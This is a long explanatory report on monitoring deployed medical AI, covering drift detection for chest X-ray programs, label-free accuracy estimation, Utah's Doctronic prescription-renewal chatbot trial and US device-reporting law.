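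In this simulation, the team ran old films through the system as if they were new, 898 at the first trust and 564 at the second. The team didn't introduce artificial changes, such as blur or a different patient mix, and neither vendor updated its program during the study. Without a known change to detect, the study couldn't measure the detection rate or delay. It also couldn't measure the false alarm rate, because nobody knows which alarms were false.

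For the input signal, the team converted each film into an internal representation with RAD-DINO, a Microsoft image model, and calculated how far it was from the average. They flagged 78 of the 898 films at the first trust as outliers and report that 90% of these had real image-quality problems, mostly poor positioning. This is useful for quality control, but the number of outliers doesn't indicate whether the inputs had changed. The team set the threshold slightly above the level that a tenth of the same films would exceed, so it was bound to flag a little under 10% of them.

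The output charts adjusted for each patient's age and sex. A statistical model estimated the chance p that the program would report a given finding in a patient of that age and sex. To detect a doubling of the odds, the chart adds ln(2/(1 + p)) when the program reports the finding and subtracts ln(1 + p) when it doesn't. If p is 10%, a positive output adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. If p is 40%, a positive adds only 0.36, so a run of elderly patients with the expected number of findings does not raise the chart's total. The team used a separate chart to detect a halving of the odds. They simulated 5,000 stable sequences for each finding and set the threshold so that about 5% of them would cause a false alarm.

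Most charts stayed within their limits. One program reported diffuse upper airspace opacity more often than expected, and an unfolded aorta and calcification of the aortic arch less often. The other reported mediastinal masses more often than expected. The study didn't establish whether any of these changes involved mistakes.

For rare findings, a chart that signals no change is weak evidence that nothing has changed. If a program reports a finding on 1% of films, 898 films will produce about nine positive results, and halving the rate midway through would remove only two or three of them.

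The third signal was how often human readers accepted the program's output. Four readers at each trust reviewed 18 cases in each of ten sessions. Agreement was steady at the first trust. At the second, it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the last, based on the fitted model, although no individual reader crossed the control limits. Readers may have begun to rely on the program too much, or they may have learned when it was right. Luis and colleagues accept that they can't distinguish between these explanations without reference answers. If a program reports without a radiologist, this signal is available only for the films that radiologists read for an audit.

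The results for inputs and outputs come from the first trust only, because the platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days and the team tried to extract the second trust's data after that deadline. In live use, a hospital investigating harm that occurred two months earlier would also have found the raw data deleted. The team recommends longer retention and automatic archiving.

FAMOS therefore shows that hospitals can run such a monitor without sharing images. Testing whether it would detect a harmful change early enough to matter requires a trial with known changes, or long use alongside reference answers. Luis and colleagues also cite monitoring programmes already running in radiology departments at the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Unilabs.

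### Too many charts

FAMOS used a separate chart for each finding, program and direction of change, and did not correct for the number of charts. If each program reported 20 findings, there would be 80 charts. At a 5% false alarm rate, chance alone would produce an average of four alarms, the same number the study found. The team acknowledges that some of its signals may be due to chance.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of charts. With 80 charts and an overall limit of 5%, each chart gets 0.0625%. This raises the threshold on every chart, so changes take longer to detect. Hospitals can shorten this delay by choosing a few important signals in advance and using the others as background information for an investigation.

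Repeating a test over time causes the same problem. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every week on new films, will raise two or three false alarms a year. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) describes a monitoring method for robots that limits the chance of any false warning over the whole time it runs. With that limit set at 1%, it detected gradually worsening conditions up to 11 times as fast as a baseline method. Hospitals would need to test it on their own data, where seasons and staff rotas also cause gradual changes.

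### Comparing two sets of images

An output chart tracks one number, but an internal representation may contain a thousand. A monitor can check whether these numbers have changed by using a two-sample test, which estimates how surprising the difference between two groups would be if both came from the same source.

Suppose the groups are 200 reference films and 200 recent ones. The program calculates a distance between them. It then splits all 400 films at random into two new groups of 200 and calculates the distance again. It does this 999 times. If nine of the random splits produce a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 9)/(1 + 999), or 0.01, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

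The choice of distance determines which changes the test can detect. For a single quantity such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the shares of patients below each value and uses the largest gap. If 30% of the reference patients and 45% of the recent ones are under 50, the gap at that age is 15 percentage points. For long lists of numbers, researchers often use maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many features calculated from each image. It can also detect changes in spread or in combinations of numbers.

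*CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) combined many such comparisons into one score. It used a public collection of chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital, with films from 2013 as the reference and those from 2014 treated as a live stream. Every day, the monitor compared the previous 30 days of films with the reference on scanner and patient details, an internal representation and the program's output probabilities. It put the differences on a common scale and gave more weight to those that had tracked the program's accuracy in the 2013 data.

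The team then disrupted the stream by substituting films that the program found difficult, by adding side views, and by adding X-rays of children. They report that the combined score agreed with measured accuracy. In the first experiment, though, this agreement was partly a result of the design, because the team chose the difficult films using the program's own probabilities, which the monitor also tracked. They also note that the collection's reference answers changed in early 2014, when radiologists began to label films that software had previously labelled from the reports. A drop in measured accuracy around then could have come from the change in labels.

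### COVID-19 as a natural experiment

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detection on a change that occurred naturally. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, so the data included the first wave of COVID-19. The disease produced a pattern in the lungs that had been uncommon before, and patients with other illnesses came to hospital less often.

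A test that combined image representations with the program's outputs detected the change, with some delay. The program's average AUC over 14 findings stayed almost the same, so a monitor that tracked only that average would have missed one of the largest changes in chest imaging in decades.

The team also created artificial changes by adding patients from one group to samples of 4,000 X-rays. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected increases in inpatients or people over 65 only when they reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. A monitor can therefore be much less sensitive to changes among older patients, who have most of the X-rays.

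Sample size was just as important. With 4,000 films, the test detected a 40% increase in men, but with 500 it never came close to raising an alarm, even at the largest increase the team tried. A hospital that takes 400 films a week would need ten weeks to collect 4,000.

The stable AUC is less reassuring than it looks. In one artificial shift between hospital sites, average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings changed more. Software also extracted the reference answers from radiologists' reports, and it might make different mistakes when the reports change.

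Kore and colleagues also explain how an unnoticed change can mislead an audit. Suppose a program makes errors on 8% of men and 20% of women. An auditor reads films from 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once the patient mix. The expected error rate for that mix is 9.2%. If the mix reverses, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but an auditor who keeps the old sampling plan will still measure about 9.2%.

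### When alarms and accuracy disagree

In the COVID-19 data, the inputs changed while average accuracy stayed the same. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) reproduced that mismatch exactly. A typical X-ray program calculates its outputs as weighted sums of the numbers in its internal representation. If an output is a + b, then raising a by 3 and lowering b by 3 changes the representation but leaves the output unchanged. The team found such a change for all 18 outputs of two public chest X-ray classifiers and applied it at three sizes. A two-sample test on the representation raised an alarm in all six cases, while a test on the outputs raised none.

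They then altered real X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and changes in brightness. The representation test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. On unaltered films, both tests raised alarms in 3% to 7% of trials. Although the representation test was the most sensitive, it was poor at predicting how much the Brier score would rise. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the disease is present, 0 if not). The average change in output probabilities predicted that rise best, but the representation was better at predicting loss of AUC. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before it chooses a signal.

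The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. When Badea and colleagues deliberately shifted the outputs of two further networks, the larger shifts made the predicted probabilities less accurate and triggered the output test but not the representation test. In the original two classifiers, however, the representation test caught 83% of such shifts. All these shifts were artificial, and both original classifiers had AUCs below the team's preset minimum of 0.75. The study is good evidence that the mismatches can occur, but poor evidence of how often they occur in hospitals.

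Monitoring the program's outputs can also miss a drop in accuracy. Suppose 40 of the 400 weekly films are abnormal, and the program flags 38 of them along with 42 normal films. After a scanner update, it flags 28 abnormal films and 52 normal ones. The flag rate is still 20%, so the CUSUM chart stays flat, but the program now misses 12 abnormal films a week instead of 2.

An output can also be stable because it doesn't work. In the two public classifiers, seven of the 18 listed outputs, including those for lung nodules and masses, were effectively constant, so a chart of any of them would never raise an alarm.

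### Estimating accuracy without reference answers

Several methods go further and try to estimate the error rate itself. The most direct uses the program's stated confidence. If the program gives each of 100 films a 90% chance of being classified correctly, about ten should be wrong. This works only if the stated confidence is accurate, and a change in the data can increase a program's errors without lowering its confidence. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) concludes that confidence-based estimates understated the true error rate after such changes. Its evidence comes from radar, but the reasoning also applies to X-rays.

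Importance weighting reuses old cases with known answers. If women made up 10% of the validation study and now make up half of the patients, the study's results for women count for more in the new estimate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes the usual assumption behind this method, which in effect rules out concept drift, such as a new definition of a disease.

A third method estimates how common a disease has become. Suppose a program flags 90% of films with the disease and 10% of those without it, and the share it flags rises from 18% to 26%. If only the share of patients who are ill has changed, that share is now (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 20%, up from 10%. But the program would also flag about 26% if the disease were as common as before and a new scanner had raised the false-positive rate from 10% to 19%. The outputs alone can't distinguish these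 explanations. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that such methods must start with a reasonably accurate classifier, an assumption that later papers rarely mention.

Choosing between models may be easier than measuring the accuracy of one. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models at new hospitals without using reference answers. In the best case, the rank correlation with their true order was 0.943, meaning that only two adjacent models were swapped. Even with a correct ranking, a hospital still wouldn't know whether the best model is good enough.

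Developers can also prepare for particular changes before they happen. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) describes a method that simulates how X-rays might have looked if taken on a different scanner, then measures how much worse a classifier performs on them. Across scanner changes, the predicted changes in performance correlated with the actual changes at 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best conventional method. A hospital could use this method to estimate the effect of a planned scanner replacement, but not the effect of a change that nobody thought to simulate.

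In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) propose building runtime monitors from shift detectors, programs that check whether each input resembles the data used in testing. The monitor sends doubtful cases to a person and stores the result of every check. Over time, the stored results could be used to estimate how likely the whole system is to fail.

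One way to estimate the error rate in use is to combine the detector's results with error rates from a validation study. Suppose the program was wrong on 2% of ordinary films and 20% of those the detector flagged. If the detector flags 5% of films in use, the expected error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20%, or 2.9%. If it later flags 15%, the estimate rises to 4.7%. This assumes that flagged films in use are as difficult as flagged films in the study, and that the detector picks up the changes that cause errors. The experiments by Badea and colleagues give reasons to doubt both assumptions. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest the risk estimate as future work, and they tested neither it nor the example medical system in their paper.

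### When treatment changes the answer

Even when outcomes arrive, the program may have influenced them. Suppose a program predicts from an X-ray whether a patient with fragile bones will have a fracture within two years. It flags 100 people, of whom 40 would have a fracture without treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and the treatment prevents half of the fractures. Only 20 people then have a fracture, so 20% of the program's warnings appear correct instead of 40%.

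More effective treatment makes the program look less accurate. If a hospital recalibrated the program to match these outcomes, the risk estimates would fall, doctors would treat fewer people, and fractures would rise again.

The most reliable remedy is to withhold the program's output for a small random group of patients and compare them with the rest. Because the group is random, its outcomes show what would have happened without the output, provided that doctors treat these patients as they would have before the program existed. Withholding the output is also hard to justify ethically if the treatment is known to work.

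A hospital can instead use the patients whom doctors did not treat. If 80 of the 100 received treatment and 8 of the other 20 had a fracture, each untreated patient represents five people, which gives the correct total of 40. But doctors rarely choose at random whom to treat. If they left the healthiest people untreated and only 4 of the 20 had a fracture, the estimate would be 20. Statisticians can adjust for differences such as age and earlier fractures if the records contain every important reason for treating someone and some patients of each kind went untreated.

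The problem largely disappears if the reference answer describes the patient at the time of the X-ray, because later treatment can't change whether a tumour was visible on the film. A radiologist's reading or a prompt CT scan is therefore a better reference answer for monitoring than a later outcome such as a fracture, which treatment can prevent. The reading is only better if the radiologist hasn't seen the program's result. If readers adopt the program's opinion, it will look increasingly accurate when compared with their reports, and the rising agreement at the second FAMOS trust could reflect this.

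### What to do after an alarm

The first response should usually be to investigate, which can include checking whether a scanner, an exposure setting or a referral pattern has changed, and whether the right films are reaching the program. Badea and colleagues argue that a representation alarm without a change in outputs justifies only an investigation. An alarm is also a good reason to have radiologists read extra films from the affected period, because a problem is most likely there.

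If the change is confined to one source, the hospital can restrict the program while it waits for the readings. For example, radiologists could read the films from a new scanner while the program continues to handle the rest. Little is lost if the alarm is false, so the hospital doesn't need proof of harm before acting.

Recalibration adjusts the program's probabilities or its threshold, and it requires recent reference answers. If disease is present in 20% of the films that the program scores at 10%, recalibration can correct the score. It can't help a program that has started to score healthy patients above ill ones. Recalibration also changes the program, so the hospital has to validate the program again and may need the manufacturer's or a regulator's agreement.

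Hospitals should withdraw an imaging AI when an audit finds more misses than the agreed limit, or when nobody can explain a large change and the possible harm is serious. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (Sconfienza, 2026) recommends that hospitals adopt such "stop rules" and make someone responsible for them. Hospitals also need enough radiologists to take over the reading.

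## Prescription renewal by AI: limits on an open-ended system

In January 2026, Utah launched a trial of a program that renews prescriptions by chat, made by Doctronic, a New York company. The program uses generative AI, in which a language model writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Patients can type anything, and the program composes its own replies, whereas an X-ray program receives one kind of image and returns a fixed set of scores.

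Doctronic claims authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop" in its *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, a page on the company's website. But a doctor was still approving every renewal in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news article. The program was therefore not yet autonomous, but the trial is designed to make it so in stages.

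### What the state agreed to

Only licensed professionals may prescribe, but a 2024 Utah law lets the state suspend such rules for companies testing AI. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. All the parties had signed it by 24 October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The state's licensing division agrees not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company follows the terms. Federal law still applies, and patients keep their right to sue.

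The program may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. Schedule C of the agreement lists 192 permitted drugs or combinations, from vitamin E to blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances and injectables. Patients get a limited number of renewals before they have to see a clinician, but the agreement doesn't give the number.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
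|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Published accounts of these phases differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed agreement is a more reliable source, although the office's director can amend the plan in writing.

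Every month, Doctronic must report how many requests the program accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm from a renewal that it learns of.

Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. No event automatically suspends the program. The agreement names things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the program, but sets no level that the program has to reach, so the trial in effect has no stated limit on its error rate. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says only that the program must show "consistent safety" before it moves to phase 2.

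### One renewal, step by step

The steps below come from the agreement. The patient is a hypothetical 58-year-old woman who has run out of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug.

1. She opens an account, acknowledges a notice that she is dealing with generative AI, and proves her identity through an outside service.
2. She photographs her pill bottle. Software reads the drug and dose and matches the name on the label to her identity. If it can't, the request ends there.
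3. The program looks her up in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
4. The chatbot confirms the drug and dose, then asks why she takes it, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests, allergies and symptoms.
5. The program compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or refers her to a doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point.
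6. In phase 1, a doctor reviews the approved renewal.
7. The pharmacist receives it, marked as coming from an AI, and can refer it back to a Doctronic doctor.

When the chatbot asks about side effects, she types, "Nothing really, though my lips puffed up last week after some strawberries." Lisinopril can cause swelling of the face and throat that blocks the airway, sometimes after years of use, so a doctor should see her before she takes any more. The first three steps find nothing wrong because her identity, the drug and the dose are all correct. Her safety depends on whether the program flags the swelling even though she dismissed it. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave a similar example in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash while asking for a renewal.

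The program can't learn some facts through conversation. A comment in Drug Topics (2026) points out that it can't take a patient's blood pressure to see whether lisinopril is working, but a pharmacist can.

### Rules that software can enforce

| Ordinary software can check | Depends on the conversation |
|---|---|
| The drug is on the list | Whether a new symptom is a side effect |
| The dose matches the latest pharmacy record | Whether the drug is still working |
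| The renewal is for 30, 60 or 90 days | Whether the patient understood the question |
| The patient hasn't used up the permitted renewals | Whether the answer is complete and true |

An enforcer outside the language model can apply every rule in the left column. It blocks any renewal for a drug that isn't on the list, whatever the patient persuades the chatbot to write. This matters because outside testers found potential vulnerabilities when they tried to trick the system, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the trial. The office said that hard stops prevent the program from dispensing controlled substances, and that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

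The enforcer depends on the quality of its list, which has some odd entries. The state says the program won't handle addictive substances, but the second entry contains butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming. The state also says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally adjust using blood tests. Another entry is ketorolac, a strong painkiller whose US label limits the tablets to five days, although the program's shortest renewal is 30 days.

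Engineers can turn some judgements into rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), from May, proposes a fixed set of questions before any renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, all of which reduce clotting. The questions cover signs of bleeding, recent use of aspirin or similar painkillers, and planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the patient to a doctor. (The proposal doesn't name ticagrelor, a similar drug on the list.)

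Such a rule works only if the patient answers correctly. Black stools can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach, but iron tablets also turn stools black. A patient who takes both iron and apixaban may answer "no" because she assumes the iron is the cause.

### Why generative systems are harder to bound

A hospital can keep children's X-rays away from a program that developers tested only on adults, but a prescription renewal system has no comparable way to keep out untested sentences. A patient whose lips swelled might write that they puffed up, that her mouth felt tight or that she looked like a boxer. She might mention it under allergies, or in Spanish. The system could refer everyone who writes something unfamiliar to a doctor, but that would be a large share of patients.

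A language model can also answer the same message differently each time, because developers usually set it to pick each word partly at random from the likely ones. If it follows up on the swollen lips 95% of the time, a tester who sends the same message ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it fail. Developers can reduce the randomness, but a slightly different wording may still produce a different reply.

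Many chatbots run on a language model from another company, which may update or withdraw it. The agreement doesn't specify who makes the model behind Doctronic's program, and it doesn't require new tests or a return to phase 1 when the model changes. A sensible rule would be to keep using one version of the model and test any replacement before switching. The test needs simulated patients, not just replays of old conversations, because the new model may ask questions that the original patients never answered.

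Doctronic's own adjustments raise the same problem. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Earlier results no longer apply after such a change, just as they no longer apply when an X-ray program's threshold is changed.

The company also plans to have a language model review every conversation for errors. This is cheap and covers far more conversations than doctors can read. But if the reviewing model is similar to the one being checked, both may miss the same remark, and the review can't reveal what the patient left out.

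### The first five months

Before the trial, Doctronic cited a study by its own staff in which the program's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. The study did not test prescription renewals.

The trial's first figures, published in May, also come from doctors who work for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed that caution was appropriate in 69% of the clinical referrals and considered it excessive in the other 31%. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small.

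For every 100 renewals that the program recommended, the first doctor approved 91 and wanted more information about nine. A second doctor reviewed those nine and approved about six, which produced the headline figure of 97%. That figure is too high, because the second doctor didn't review the other 91 and would probably have objected to some of them.

The doctors judged each renewal on the information the program had gathered, so even perfect agreement would not rule out errors caused by missing information. Suppose a hospital stopped a patient's drug last week, but the old prescription is still active in the pharmacy record. If the patient doesn't mention the change, the program will approve the renewal and so will the doctor. The May memo lists other facts that a pharmacy record usually lacks, including laboratory results, blood pressure and new diagnoses.

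The status page reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, and said the disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. These results are encouraging for the program and doctors together, but they can't show what would have happened without the doctors.

### Objections and changes

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately, in a request signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that they had heard of the agreement only after the program started. The state refused the next day, mainly because doctors were reviewing every renewal, which will no longer be true in phase 3. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for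 strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

In its May memo, the office considered requiring access to patients' full medical records. The memo cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and such a rule could exclude many of them. The office instead recommended that Doctronic ask patients for access or offer them a free video visit, and record the reason if they decline.

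The memo's main defence is that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Covering doctors approve refill requests with little review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The comparison is fair for a single refill, but the memo concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic's program handles.

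The memo also proposed to:

- remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and similar drugs from the list
- limit the first renewal of a blood thinner to 30 days and require a doctor's visit at about day 90
- require a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic
- delete the company's statement that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

In July, the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The agreement's 12-month term ran until about 24 October 2026 and could be extended once, by up to a year.

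The state has meanwhile gone further with other companies. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three trials announced on 5 October. In one, August AI will renew prescriptions and screen patients for suicidal thoughts. In another, Nolla Health will use AI to prescribe certain acne drugs to patients who may never have taken them. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI's list has about 148 drugs and that the company will start with the lower-risk ones.

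### What reviewed renewals can show

Staged review is good at finding common errors. The table assumes one renewal per patient and doctors who recognise every error.

| True frequency of an error | Chance of at least one in phase 1 (250 renewals) | Chance of at least one in phases 1 and 2 (1,250 renewals) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 71% |
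| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 12% |

Doctors will find out within weeks if the program regularly misreads doses, but if it misses one dangerous symptom in every 10,000 renewals, they probably won't see an example before phase 3. By the rule of three, 1,250 renewals without a serious error are compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 400.

Review coverage is worse for individual drugs. Spread over 192 entries, 1,250 patients average between six and seven per drug. If apixaban accounts for 2% of renewals, doctors will have reviewed only 25 apixaban renewals by the end of phase 2. The version in Becker's Hospital Review, with 250 reviews in each class of drug, would be considerably better. Blood thinners are one of the nine classes on the list, so that small and risky group would get 250 reviews.

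Phase 3 would be slow to find rare errors. If the program handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes a dangerous error in one of them, a 10% sample would take ten months on average to include such an error, and a 5% sample would take 20 months.

A doctor who reads the conversation also can't see what happens afterwards. A patient who bleeds two months later goes to a hospital, which may never tell Doctronic. The state would need to match renewals with hospital admissions and compare these patients with similar people whose doctors renewed their prescriptions. If 2% of people on blood thinners normally have a serious bleed in a year, a study would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. Each group would be three times as large as the number of people phases 1 and 2 cover for all drugs together.

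### The FDA's discussion paper

States license medical professionals, while the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic's executives regard their program as the practice of medicine and wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Some experts believe the program falls under the agency's authority. Under the agreement, Doctronic is responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs.

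In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might assess AI in medicine. The paper is not guidance, and public consultation closed on 19 October. It bases risk on how autonomously a program acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. A vitamin D renewal that a doctor approves would rank low on both scales, and an apixaban renewal that nobody reads would rank high on both. Doctronic's phases raise autonomy for every drug at the same time. Using both scales, the state could let vitamin D move to phase 2 while doctors continued to approve blood thinners in advance.

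The paper also discusses competency tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly told the Associated Press that AI should meet rigorous standards like those for doctors, who go through years of testing before they can practise.

A competency test can present rare dangers far more often than they occur in ordinary practice. Suppose one patient in 2,000 mentions a dangerous symptom in passing, and the program catches it in all 300 simulated conversations that include it. Its miss rate for such remarks is then probably below 1%, which means fewer than one miss in 200,000 renewals. Showing this with ordinary renewals would take about 600,000 of them. But the result holds only for symptoms the testers thought of, and only if simulated patients talk like real ones, so the clinical stage has to check for other symptoms and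 for differences in how real patients talk.

The paper's most contentious question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. The case for this is that no practical trial will find a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, and that delay also harms patients. The May memo cites an estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed, though a renewal service could prevent only some of them. The case against is that the first users bear the extra risk, and that the trade fails if monitoring misses the harm.

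Utah's plan is nearly the opposite of that exchange. Doctors read every renewal when the program has the least autonomy and at most 10% when it has the most, and harm is reported only if Doctronic happens to hear of it. To make the exchange worthwhile, the state would need to start tracking hospital admissions before doctors stop approving renewals.

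## Legal duties to monitor: the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires the company to report only the harm it learns of. Similarly, American law requires medical device manufacturers to report the deaths, injuries and dangerous malfunctions they hear about, but no general rule makes them measure how often a device is wrong. European and British law also require manufacturers to look for problems.

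Only statutes and regulations create duties that a regulator can enforce. In guidance, the regulator explains how it interprets those duties and what it recommends. In a passage quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens, the FDA writes that its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Discussion papers and requests for comment have even less force.

### United States: reporting known harm

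A manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurred. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Under the regulation, published on eCFR as *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the 30 days start when information "from any source", which could include a phone call from one radiologist, reasonably suggests a connection.

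Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient diagnostic centres have narrower duties. They must report a death linked to a device to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. They must report a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. They don't have to report malfunctions, even dangerous ones, but can do so voluntarily. Doctors' offices and patients who use a device at home are exempt from these duties.

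Manufacturers must also keep a file of complaints, meaning any written, electronic or spoken claims that a device on sale is unsafe, unreliable or performs badly. They must evaluate each complaint to decide whether it is reportable. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires hospitals to keep adverse-event files and send the FDA a yearly summary. None of these records has to include a device's ordinary outputs, which a hospital would need to calculate an error rate.

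The FDA can demand such data in particular cases. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets it order a manufacturer to study a device already on sale, for instance if a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan, and the study normally lasts up to three years. For the highest-risk devices, the agency can make a study a condition of approval. A section 522 order could require a random audit that would reveal a rise in missed findings, but the FDA has to decide to issue the order for that device.

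Most recalls are voluntary decisions by the manufacturer. RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, a guide from a professional society for regulatory staff, notes that a recall doesn't always require people to stop using the product. In the FreeStyle Libre 3 correction, for example, only people with affected sensors had to stop. The FDA can also order a manufacturer to halt distribution and tell users to stop using a device if it finds a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. A hospital can switch off its own program at any time without permission.

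### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer that discovers a drop in accuracy may want to retrain its program, but a significant change to a device normally requires a new application to the FDA. The manufacturer can avoid the delay of a new application with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes in the original application so that the FDA can authorise them together with the device, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

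A plan has three parts: the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of an X-ray program could get permission to retrain it for new scanners if the new version still detects at least 99% of abnormal films in a specified test. The manufacturer couldn't use the plan to release a version that detects 98.5%, or to start analysing children's films if the plan covered only adults. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

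The guidance is optional, but an authorised plan sets binding limits on what the manufacturer can change on its own. The plan speeds up repairs once the manufacturer knows that something is wrong. Detecting the fault is a separate problem, about which the FDA has so far mostly asked questions.

### What the FDA is planning

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked how people measure the performance of AI devices in use. The agency wrote that most current evaluation relies on old data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked which measures hospitals and companies use, what leads them to investigate, how they define a fall in performance, and how they divide the work between automated checks and human experts. It was most interested in methods already used at scale in clinics.

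Comments on the request closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA stated that the request proposed no change in policy. Its August 2026 discussion paper on AI in medicine is not guidance either. The questions were basic, which suggests that the agency had not yet settled on a standard way to monitor these devices.

In the coming year, the FDA may finalize its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which has been in draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that this is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. The agency also plans draft guidance on generative AI and final guidance on applications to sell surgical robots. None of the three would be binding, so a manufacturer could meet the underlying legal requirements in another way.

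In November 2026, ECRI, a patient safety non-profit, announced that it had a contract with the FDA to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals over time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports the details from a talk by ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker. He was still looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable or contract value.

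ECRI has also begun accepting reports about AI through its existing network for reporting device problems, and has received the first ones. This gives hospitals another place to report malfunctions that federal rules don't require them to disclose. It doesn't help with errors that nobody has noticed. The evaluation project is more promising for those.

### European Union: a duty to look

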